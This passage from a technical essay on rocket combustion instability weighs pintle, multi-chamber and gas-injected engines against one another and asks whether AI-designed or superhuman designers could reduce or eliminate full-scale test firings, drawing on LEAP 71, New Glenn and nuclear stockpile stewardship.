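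Even the number of smaller engines flown is uncertain. Stoddard put it at about 200, but a later TRW announcement, SpaceRef's *TRW-Built Pintle Rocket Engine Promises to Lower Launch Costs*, says more than 140. The two counts may use different definitions. The announcement also says that TRW had tested more than 50 different pintle engines and that all were stable.

"No instability" also seems to mean only no acoustic instability, since a pintle evidently does not prevent chugging, or low-frequency oscillation. While the lunar descent engine was throttling, its pressure oscillated at low frequency by about 140 kilopascals from peak to trough, at least 20 percent of the chamber pressure in the range where this occurred. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental study on the combustion and pressure drop characteristics*, found low-frequency oscillations in a small kerosene and oxygen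 pintle engine and attributed them mainly to a low injector pressure drop, as in the RL10.

Evidence of high-frequency instability is weaker. In *Transient spray combustion characteristics in a gas–liquid pintle rocket engine* (2024), Jin, Zhu and colleagues simulated a rectangular methane and oxygen chamber and excited its first transverse mode by imposing a sideways disturbance. Any chamber will resonate if disturbed at the right frequency, so this does not show that the flame could sustain the wave alone. In 1951, engineers at the University of Michigan encountered a high-frequency instability in a small engine with a sliding plunger that covered and uncovered its injection holes. They cured it by making the chamber wider and shorter, but their injector only loosely resembled TRW's.

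Casiano and colleagues note that the pintle may also burn propellant less efficiently than an injector with many elements. Its tip sits in hot, recirculating gas. *Effect of Pintle Injector Element Geometry on Combustion* (Vasques and Haidn, 2017) reports that stainless steel tips failed in small methane and oxygen firings. A copper alloy tip lasted slightly longer but failed at higher chamber pressure.

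### Several small chambers

Soviet designers often fed several chambers from one set of pumps. The RD-170 has four chambers and produces about 7,900 kilonewtons, slightly more than an F-1 produces in a vacuum. Each chamber is 38 centimetres wide, with a first tangential mode near 2,040 hertz. A single chamber with the same total cross-section would be 76 centimetres wide, and its first tangential mode would be near 1,020 hertz.

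At the higher frequency of a narrower chamber, the same variation in combustion delays covers more of each cycle, so the burning is less able to stay in step with the wave. Halving the width also doubles the wall area per unit of volume, which increases friction but leaves more wall to cool. Engineers can test one chamber at a quarter of the engine's propellant flow and reuse a proven chamber in another engine. The two-chamber RD-180, for example, is derived from the RD-170.

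Adding chambers also increases the chance of failure. If each chamber has an independent 1 percent chance of going unstable, an engine with four has a 3.9 percent chance that at least one will.

Dividing an engine into several chambers does not guarantee stability, since the four-chamber RD-0110 sometimes became unstable as it started. The 8-centimetre BKD chamber also became unstable, despite its small size. The RD-170's designers did not rely on chamber size alone, and fired single injectors to map the unstable region.

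### Engines that inject hot gas

In a staged-combustion engine, a preburner burns most or all of one propellant with a little of the other. The hot gas drives the pumps and then enters the main chamber, where the rest of the propellant burns. A propellant that arrives as gas has no drops for a sound wave to shatter, which removes one way sound can change the burning. But the gas can resonate in the injector tubes, and the wave can still affect the flow of the other propellant and the mixing of the two.

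Public records describe a few useful test firings. In 1996, the American company Aerojet ran the RD-0120, a Soviet hydrogen engine, at 25 to 100 percent of its rated power. Casiano and colleagues report no combustion instability at any power level, including during a 480-second run at 25 percent. The following year, Rocketdyne throttled the Space Shuttle main engine down to 17 percent. Vibration sensors showed no sign of instability, but none of the fast instruments measured chamber pressure. The pressure drop across the oxygen injector was also too small to measure reliably.

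These tests covered two hydrogen engines that still injected their oxygen as a liquid. They mainly show that mature engines could run smoothly at low power, and they provide little evidence of whether hot gas makes a new design stable. Analysts also did not treat hot gas as sufficient protection. *Calculations of combustion response profiles and oscillations* examined the Shuttle engine with and without baffles, and calculated how baffles and absorbers changed the fluctuation in burning needed to sustain a wave.

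Injecting both propellants as gas should remove drops from the main chamber. SpaceX's methane-fuelled Raptor does this, but the company has published little about its stability tests, so outsiders cannot judge how much it helps. Purdue's small-scale sliding-tube combustor also burned gaseous propellants and often oscillated strongly, so gas injection alone does not guarantee stability.

### Inherent stability or selection?

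A good flight record is weak evidence that a type of engine is inherently stable. Every F-1 worked in flight, but many of the engine's early injectors went unstable. By the time an engine flies, its developers have usually changed or abandoned the versions that failed. If they publish only the final design's results, a type of engine that was hard to stabilize can look as safe as one that never had a problem.

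Selection of the surviving designs explains the Soviet record better than it explains TRW's. Stoddard's claim covers every pintle engine TRW developed, including those that never flew, and none had damping devices that could have hidden an unstable design. Selection therefore cannot explain TRW's record unless the company left out some failures.

A different kind of selection may still have affected TRW's record. Stoddard says TRW did not normally consider instability when designing an engine, and a company that expects no instability has less reason to look hard for it. Only about 1 percent of the lunar descent engine's tests used bombs. TRW also built many small engines and very few large ones, so its total count is weak evidence about engines of the F-1's size. SpaceX's Merlin, a larger pintle engine than most of TRW's, has flown thousands of times, but its development firings are mostly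 unpublished.

Instability can also appear after a design looks settled. Research Features reports that instability was a problem in the later development and testing of Aestus, an upper-stage engine for Europe's Ariane 5. If the engineers had published their results earlier, Aestus might have counted as another stable design.

A fairer comparison would include every design that each company fired, sorted by size and propellant, with the number of bomb tests and their results. No such collection is public. The available evidence suggests that pintle injectors are less prone to acoustic instability than ordinary injectors, at least in small engines. For multi-chamber and gas-injected engines, there is too little evidence to separate the effect of the layout from that of careful development.

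### How many firings margin saves

Engines with large margins still went through full-scale tests:

| Engine | Protection against instability | Reported ground tests | Tests concerned with stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 | baffles, added during the search | about 3,200 | about 2,000 |
| Lunar descent engine | pintle | over 2,800 | 31 with bombs |
| TRW's 2,900-kilonewton engine | pintle | 16 | 4 |
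| J-2X | baffles and cavities | 46 | bomb tests in all three engines |

The lunar descent engine had nearly as many tests as the F-1, but its developers needed them to check throttling, efficiency and wear, not to find a stable injector. The comparison is rough because the descent engine was much smaller and far less expensive to fire. The 16 firings of TRW's large engine were a demonstration, so a flight version would have needed more.

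A stability margin therefore seems to avoid both redesigns and the firings needed to check them. It reduces total firings by a smaller proportion, because engineers test for many things besides stability. They still need a final stability test, since nobody knows how large the margin is until the hardware runs.

Engineers can measure that margin by deliberately moving an engine toward instability. At NASA's Lewis Research Center, Wanhainen, Bloomer and colleagues did this for acoustic liners, perforated walls with a layer of trapped gas behind them. They fired an 89-kilonewton hydrogen engine with each liner and compared the hydrogen temperatures at which it became unstable. The best liner kept the engine stable down to the lowest temperature. This gave them a margin in degrees for each design, but they had to fire the engine with every liner to get it.

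## Could superhuman designers do without full-scale firings?

A designer far more capable than any human team might have picked the best of Wanhainen and colleagues' liners, and perhaps the best injector, without testing them. Software already designs small rocket engines, but its makers still test-fire every engine.

### Engines designed by software

The best-documented program is Noyron, from the Dubai company LEAP 71. It turns performance requirements into a design that a metal 3D printer can build. In June 2024 a British test site fired the first engine Noyron designed, which burned kerosene and oxygen and produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust. AEL's *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), a notice from the site's operator, confirms the thrust and a long burn. According to *LEAP 71's AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test*, the engine worked on the first try.

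Two 20-kilonewton methane engines followed. LEAP 71 says both went from specification to firing in less than three weeks. One had an ordinary bell-shaped nozzle, and the other was an aerospike, in which exhaust from a ring-shaped chamber expands along a central spike. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that the bell-nozzle engine ran steadily at its intended pressure and thrust. The aerospike reached its full pressure of 50 bar, but start-up problems limited it to a single burn.

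| LEAP 71 engine | Thrust (kN) | Share of the F-1's 6,770 kN | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerosene, bell nozzle | 5 | 0.07% | fired in June 2024 |
| Methane, bell nozzle and aerospike | 20 each | 0.3% | both fired |
| Methane, aerospike | 200 | 3% | built by March 2026 |
| Bell nozzle, staged combustion | 2,000 | 30% | first firing planned by 2029 |

Aspire Space (2026), the customer for the 200-kilonewton engine, announced in March that a Shanghai company had printed it in one piece in 289 hours and that firings would follow later that year. As of early December, there appears to be no public report of a firing.

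None of these accounts mentions a bomb test, a damp time or a pressure spectrum. LEAP 71 reports a combustion efficiency above 93 percent for the bell-nozzle methane engine, which is good for a first firing but not evidence of stability. The F-1's baffled injector of late 1962 also reached about 93 percent, but it never returned to stable combustion after a bomb test.

Stability will also get harder to infer as the engines grow. At the same chamber pressure and with the same proportions, an engine with 100 times the thrust is 10 times as wide, and its first tangential mode has a tenth of the frequency. In a thin ring-shaped chamber, like those of the aerospikes, a wave can run around the circumference at a frequency of c/(πD), where c is the speed of sound and D is the ring's average diameter. That is 46 percent lower than the first tangential mode of a full cylinder of the same diameter,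 so experience with ordinary chambers may be a poor guide to which delays are dangerous in a ring.

It is also unclear how far this record applies to superhuman design. Aspire Space describes Noyron as a deterministic system that encodes physics, engineering logic and production methods, so it applies existing knowledge very quickly. Its makers don't expect it to replace testing. LEAP 71 co-founder Lin Kayser told 3D Printing Industry that firings generate "crucial data that can only be obtained in the real world". The company has fired a new engine about once a month. TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 commences two development tracks for 200kN aerospike & 2000kN bell-nozzle* reports that the company expects to run hundreds, if not thousands, of tests over four years as it works toward the largest engine. Those include component tests, so the number of full-scale firings could be much smaller.

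People's Daily's *活力中国调研行｜AI，不仅让火箭造得更快了……* (2026) describes a system of AI agents from the AI for Science Institute in Beijing and Peking University. Its developers say it cuts the time from concept to physical test to two weeks, and they include the ignition test in the process they have automated. At MIT, undergraduates used AI assistants to design and build small jet engines in four weeks. Zoltan Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, told MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026) that AI could greatly speed up such work, but that manufacturing limited the pace.

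Large engines can reach a test stand quickly too. Lausson (2026), in *Plus puissant, plus léger et bien moins cher*, reports that Blue Origin's Northstar, with a thrust of about 3,180 kilonewtons, got there 11 months after the company approved it. But the time before the first firing was never the main problem with combustion instability. Rocketdyne first ran the F-1 for its full duration at rated thrust in May 1962, and needed four more years to finish the injector.

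### Thinking without new data

People who write about superhuman AI disagree about how much it could work out from little evidence. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. On this view, human engineers waste most of the information in their experiments. In *Thinkism*, published the same year, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that no intelligence could discover how the human body works just by reading the existing literature and thinking, because somebody would still have to do the experiments.

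Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks how much each increase in intelligence helps when other things are scarce. The limits he lists include the speed of the physical world, missing data, chaotic systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. However, he expects a powerful AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments.

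Amodei was writing mainly about biology, where researchers may have to wait for cells to grow. A rocket firing takes seconds or minutes, so the slow part is building the hardware and preparing the stand. Missing data is a more serious limit for rocket engines than this delay. Kelly's objection is correct about quantities that nobody has measured, such as drop sizes in a particular chamber, but those measurements need not come from a full-scale engine. Yudkowsky's example shows that a clever observer can form the right hypothesis early. An engineer usually has several plausible hypotheses already, as the F-1 committee did with its list of 18, and needs evidence to choose between them.

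Engineers use firings to explore designs, calibrate models, qualify a finished design and accept each engine they build. A superhuman designer could probably replace many more firings of some kinds than of others.

### Exploring designs

Most of the F-1's 2,000 stability firings were part of a search for a stable design. A better designer could do much of this search on a computer and in small chambers, and could reject most candidates before building a full-scale version. Printed injectors also make the small tests cheaper.

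Designing a stable engine is also easier than judging an arbitrary one. A model that has to judge any engine a company might submit must be accurate right up to the stability boundary, while a designer only has to find one engine that is far from the boundary and still performs well. TRW seems to have found a family of such designs with pintle injectors, at least for small engines. There may be better designs that no human has considered, including shapes that were impossible to manufacture before metal printing.

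Demand for performance tends to push designs back toward the stability boundary, as it did on the F-1. A superhuman designer's customers would want the same performance, and the designer might find a better compromise, but not necessarily one with a large margin in everything.

Searching many designs also favors those that a model wrongly predicts to be stable. Suppose a program estimates the growth rates of 1,000 injectors that all have the same true growth rate, with a random error of 15 per second in each estimate. The estimate for the injector that looks most stable will be about 49 per second too low. That is enough to make an engine on the edge of instability look as well damped as the F-1 had to be. If the true growth rates vary as much as the errors do, about half of that injector's apparent advantage will be real.

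A capable designer would know about this effect and correct for it. But the correction depends on the size of the errors, which is least certain for the unfamiliar designs that a wide search is meant to find. Small experiments could supply some of that information. So a superhuman designer could plausibly explore designs with a handful of full-scale firings, or even none, and rely on the qualification tests to resolve the remaining doubt.

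### Calibrating models

Engineers could learn much more from each firing than the F-1's developers did. A bomb test with a yes-or-no result gives at most one bit of information. Fifty pressure sensors, each sampling 100,000 times a second, would produce 50 million readings in a 10-second firing.

Some of those numbers would reveal the damping without a bomb. Combustion noise constantly nudges each acoustic mode, and the mode responds over a narrow band of frequencies. If small waves decay at a rate ν, the width of the peak in the power spectrum at half its height is

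Δf = ν/π

A mode that decays at 51 per second, about the rate the F-1 needed, would have a spectral peak 16 hertz wide. If the mode is isolated and conditions are steady, a record of length T gives the decay rate ν with a relative error of roughly 1/√(νT), or about 4 percent for a 10-second record. Engineers could map the damping of several modes across much of the operating range by changing the mixture and pressure during a longer firing.

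A superhuman analyst could also use the same records to correct a simulation. For example, it could compare the phase of the pressure at different sensors with the simulated wave and infer where the simulated propellants burn too early. One well-instrumented firing might then be as useful as dozens of the F-1 firings.

However, an analyst can learn little about triggering from noise. In the earlier equation with a threshold at 11 percent of the chamber pressure and a limit cycle at 21 percent, a wave with an amplitude of 1 percent decays only about 1 percent more slowly than a vanishingly small one. To detect that difference with reasonable confidence, the analyst would have to know the decay rate to within about 0.5 percent. For a decay rate of 51 per second, this would take about 13 minutes of perfectly steady firing, or five times as long as a typical first-stage burn. Even then, the analyst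 would have only a hint that a threshold existed at some amplitude. Creating a large wave in the engine is a much easier way to learn how it responds to one.

Hardware size also matters, because small rigs can't reproduce a wide chamber with hundreds of interacting flames. Kayser told TCT Magazine that he hopes LEAP 71's model will be good enough for the company to focus only on "what is really different for a large engine". Combustion instability is among the things most likely to differ.

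A designer with enough computing power could simulate those interactions, and would need far fewer large firings to adjust the simulation. The strongest argument that it could avoid them entirely is that the underlying physics is the same at every scale, so a model that calculated drops, mixing, chemistry and heat loss correctly would need no adjustment. Today's models fall well short of that, and nobody would know without a large firing whether a model had become accurate enough.

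### Qualifying a design

A qualification firing checks a finished design, including assumptions the designers didn't realize they had made. Replacing it with simulation would require much more confidence in the model than using the model to explore possible designs does.

Suppose a designer calculates a 0.1 percent chance that its engine is unstable, assuming its model is right. There is also a 2 percent chance that the model is seriously wrong, in which case the engine has a 30 percent chance of being unstable. The total risk is about 0.7 percent, mostly from the possibility that the model is wrong. A more precise calculation with the same model would hardly reduce it.

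If an instability in flight cost $1 billion in lost hardware, repairs and delay, a 0.7 percent risk would mean an expected loss of about $7 million. A series of bomb tests that caught nearly all unstable engines would be worth running if it cost less than that. A superhuman designer that cared about the cost of failure might therefore ask for the tests. If they cost $1 million, it would have reason to skip them only if the total risk was below about 0.1 percent.

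A designer could get the risk that low if its predictions had been right many times for engines of similar size and type. But that record would have to come from firings or flights, so the first few engines would still need tests. After that, skipping tests would be easier to justify for small changes to a proven engine than for a new propellant or a tenfold increase in thrust.

A formal, computer-checked proof could show that a set of equations has a stable solution for a given geometry and inputs, but it could not show that the equations include every relevant process or that the factory built the engine to that geometry.

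Customers and regulators also have to accept that the engine is stable. The Space Force standard requires a firing to show combustion stability. A launch customer might not be able to follow a superhuman designer's reasoning, but could easily understand a pressure record in which the oscillation dies out in 20 milliseconds. This is an example of the institutional limits Amodei describes. The limit is probably temporary, because customers and regulators could relax their rules if AI designers built up a good record. For now, it gives AI designers a good reason to start with tests.

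### Accepting each engine

An engine built to a perfect design can still leave the factory with a blocked hole or a cracked weld. An acceptance firing is used to check the engine that will fly for such defects. However capable the designers are, their work can't reveal these defects, though better inspection might.

Solid rocket motors show that acceptance firing isn't always necessary. Firing a solid motor uses it up, so every one that flies has never been fired before. Manufacturers rely instead on process control, inspection and firings of sample motors. The same approach could work for liquid engines, especially if printers and inspection systems record every layer of metal. GKN Aerospace already uses software in Sweden that checks printing data for anomalies while a part is being made, according to 3D Printing Industry. Engineers could also run water through each injector to check its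 flow, and scan the injector for hidden cracks. A superhuman designer could make the engine less sensitive to the defects that are hardest to detect.

Solid motors also show the risk. A problem with a solid booster on a Vulcan rocket in February 2026 grounded the vehicle, and investigators were still looking for the cause in August. This single case doesn't show which approach is safer, since liquid engines that have passed acceptance firings also fail.

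Small defect rates matter more on rockets with many engines. If 1 percent of engines have a serious defect that a firing would reveal, a rocket with seven unfired engines has a 7 percent chance of carrying at least one defective engine. With 33 engines, as on SpaceX's Super Heavy booster, the chance is 28 percent. Inspection would have to catch about 96 percent of those defects to cut the risk for 33 engines to roughly 1 percent.

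Manufacturers fire new engines even when the design is old. Defence Industry Europe's *L3Harris and NASA complete successful test of new RS-25 engine for Artemis* describes the firing of the first newly produced RS-25. The RS-25 was the Space Shuttle's main engine, and the earlier Artemis Moon rockets use engines left over from the Shuttle. Engineers knew from decades of use that the design could work, but they had much less evidence about engines from the restarted production line.

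Reusable engines also reduce the number of separate acceptance firings. Each flight serves as a test of the engine before its next flight, although wear can introduce new faults. Only an engine's first flight would have no previous firing.

### What a stability model would have missed on New Glenn

On 28 May 2026, Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded during a ground firing at Cape Canaveral, damaging the company's only orbital launch site. In August, the company traced the explosion to the main oxygen valve on one of the first stage's seven BE-4 engines, which burn methane and oxygen. Engineers confirmed this from recovered hardware, according to Blue Origin's *GS1-3 Hotfire Updates* (2026).

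A perfect model of combustion instability would not have predicted this failure, because the main valve is upstream of everything such a model covers. A valve can jam, leak or break, and in high-pressure oxygen some metal parts can catch fire if they rub or if a particle hits them. Blue Origin's chief executive, Dave Limp, did not explain how the valve failed.

Several other recent faults were also outside the scope of a stability model:

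- On an earlier New Glenn launch in 2026, a leak of very cold fluid froze a hydraulic line and disturbed the second stage's thrust, as the US aviation regulator, the FAA, told SpaceNews in *Blue Origin completes investigation into New Glenn launch failure*.
- In 2022, an engine nozzle on Blue Origin's smaller New Shepard rocket broke because the engine ran hotter than expected. The FAA (2023) required 21 corrective actions.
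- Before the second ground firing of the core stage of NASA's Space Launch System, engineers had to investigate a faulty oxygen valve between the tank and one of the engines, NASA reported.

A superhuman designer would presumably model valves, seals and pipes as well as the flame, and might have noticed the weakness in the BE-4's valve from the drawings. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026) reports that Blue Origin planned to modify the valves on existing engines, including those for the Vulcan rocket. That suggests a weakness in the design rather than a single bad part, and a better designer should be able to find design weaknesses. The explosion is therefore strong evidence that a stability model can't replace engine firings, but weaker evidence that a superhuman designer of the whole engine would need them.

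Firings had also failed to reveal the problem in time. Blue Origin had run more than 100 staged-combustion tests during the BE-4's development, and New Glenn had flown three times. Even if all 21 engine flights on those launches had been faultless, the failure rate per engine flight could still have been as high as 13 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Advocates of AI design can fairly point out that firings are a poor way to find rare faults, and that understanding the mechanism is better.

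But the fault did appear in a firing on the ground, where engineers could recover the valve, and before the planned launch of 48 satellites. Blue Origin then ran many more tests of components and complete engines to understand the failure. Separately, NASA (2026) announced in July that it had agreed to fire New Glenn second stages on a test stand in Mississippi.

### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

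The United States has kept its nuclear weapons in service without an explosive test since September 1992. Weapons designers use supercomputer simulations and laboratory experiments, including some that compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Engineers also take apart a sample of weapons to look for ageing, and the directors of the weapons laboratories report each year on whether an explosive test is necessary.

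Nuclear weapons are probably the best precedent for replacing full-scale tests. A nuclear explosion involves turbulence, extreme pressure and strongly nonlinear physics, and is at least as hard to calculate as a rocket flame. If designers can be confident in a warhead that nobody has exploded for more than 30 years, it seems reasonable to expect that a superhuman team could be confident in an engine without firing it at full scale.

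However, the weapons designers can check their simulations against an unusually large archive, the results of the 1,054 explosive nuclear tests that the United States had carried out by 1992. They have also stayed close to tested designs. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the weapons, intends to base the nuclear parts of a planned new warhead, the W93, on already tested designs. This is much more like keeping an old rocket engine in production for decades, with small changes, than like designing a large methane engine with a new type of injector.

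The F-1 alone had about 3,200 full-scale tests, three times as many as the entire US nuclear programme, so the number of tests doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. But the F-1 records mostly cover one family of injectors, and companies keep most of their newer data private. An AI designer with access to all this data would be in a stronger position than any existing team, but would still have little information about engines unlike those already built.

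Weapons designers have disagreed about how much testing an archive can replace. In 1987 George Miller, Paul Brown and Carol Alonso of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory told Congress that about a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed explosive tests after deployment to resolve problems. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, replied that most of these problems came from designs that the laboratories had tested too little before deployment. Both accounts imply that a design needs thorough testing at some point, but they differ on whether testing can stop once the design is mature.

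A much older case supports the argument for simple designs with large margins. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima in 1945 without first giving the design a full-scale explosive test. The bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, and its designers trusted this mechanism after testing the parts. They also had too little uranium to spare for a trial. They did test the plutonium bomb, which depended on a very symmetrical inward explosion. Similarly, an engine with a large stability margin would need less proof than one close to instability, if its designers had some independent evidence of the margin.

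Mistakes would also come to light sooner with rocket engines than with nuclear warheads. The US has not exploded any of its stockpiled warheads since 1992, so confidence in them rests on expert judgement and indirect evidence. A rocket company would find out within a few flights if its confidence was misplaced, though the mistake would be expensive. An AI designer could therefore build a convincing record more easily with engines than with warheads.

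The United States has had strong political reasons to replace explosive nuclear tests, and has spent billions of dollars a year on the alternatives. Rocket companies have no comparable reason to avoid firings. By the earlier estimate, one fine simulation of a full engine would cost about $120 million today, so firing the engine may well be cheaper until computing costs fall.

Even the weapons agency tests new hardware when it can. In June 2026 it presented Aires Tide, an AI-designed vehicle for flight tests. According to TechNews' *美能源部亮相 AI 設計核武測試飛行器，成本降低 15 倍、研發速度快 7 倍* (2026), AI made development seven times faster and cut the cost by a factor of 15. The agency still flew the vehicle to check the design.

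### From a few firings to none

A programme that needed 20 full-scale firings instead of the F-1's 2,000 would eliminate 99 percent of them. Eliminating the last 20 would save much less, and the company would lose its chance to find out that its model was wrong before putting a rocket at risk. Superhuman design is therefore a much stronger argument for fewer firings than for none. If a company already had a test stand for other purposes, such as checking start-up and wear, it could add a few bombs to those firings at little extra cost.

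A company could skip ground tests and treat the first flight as the test, but it would still be relying on a full-scale firing to show whether the engine is stable. This could make sense for a cheap rocket with no crew, launched from a remote site, especially if the designer had good reason to expect success. A flight also reproduces some conditions that a test stand can't, such as acceleration and changing air pressure.

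The Soviet N1 Moon rocket is a discouraging example. Its first stage had 30 engines with valves that could operate only once, so engineers could not fire an engine and then fly it. Instead, they fired samples from each batch, and they never fired the complete first stage on the ground. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. The causes varied, but some problems appeared only when the engines, pipes and control system worked together. Better designers might have avoided these problems, but a ground firing of the whole stage would probably have revealed some of them at lower cost.

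Finding a fault in flight costs more partly because one bad engine can destroy the others. Suppose an untested engine has a 5 percent chance of failing each time it runs. On a test stand, each failure would destroy one engine. On a rocket with seven engines, if any failure destroyed the vehicle, about 30 percent of launches would be lost. The wreckage might also sink to the bottom of the sea. Blue Origin would have had a harder time confirming the cause without the valve from New Glenn.

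Launch crews can combine the two approaches. Clamps held the Saturn V on the pad until all five F-1s were running, and many later rockets also have their engines checked before release. Even if a company had never fired its engine before launch day, those few seconds would be a full-scale ground test. A computer could detect an instability that began during start-up and shut the engines down, though perhaps too late to save them. The check would not reveal an instability triggered only later in the flight.
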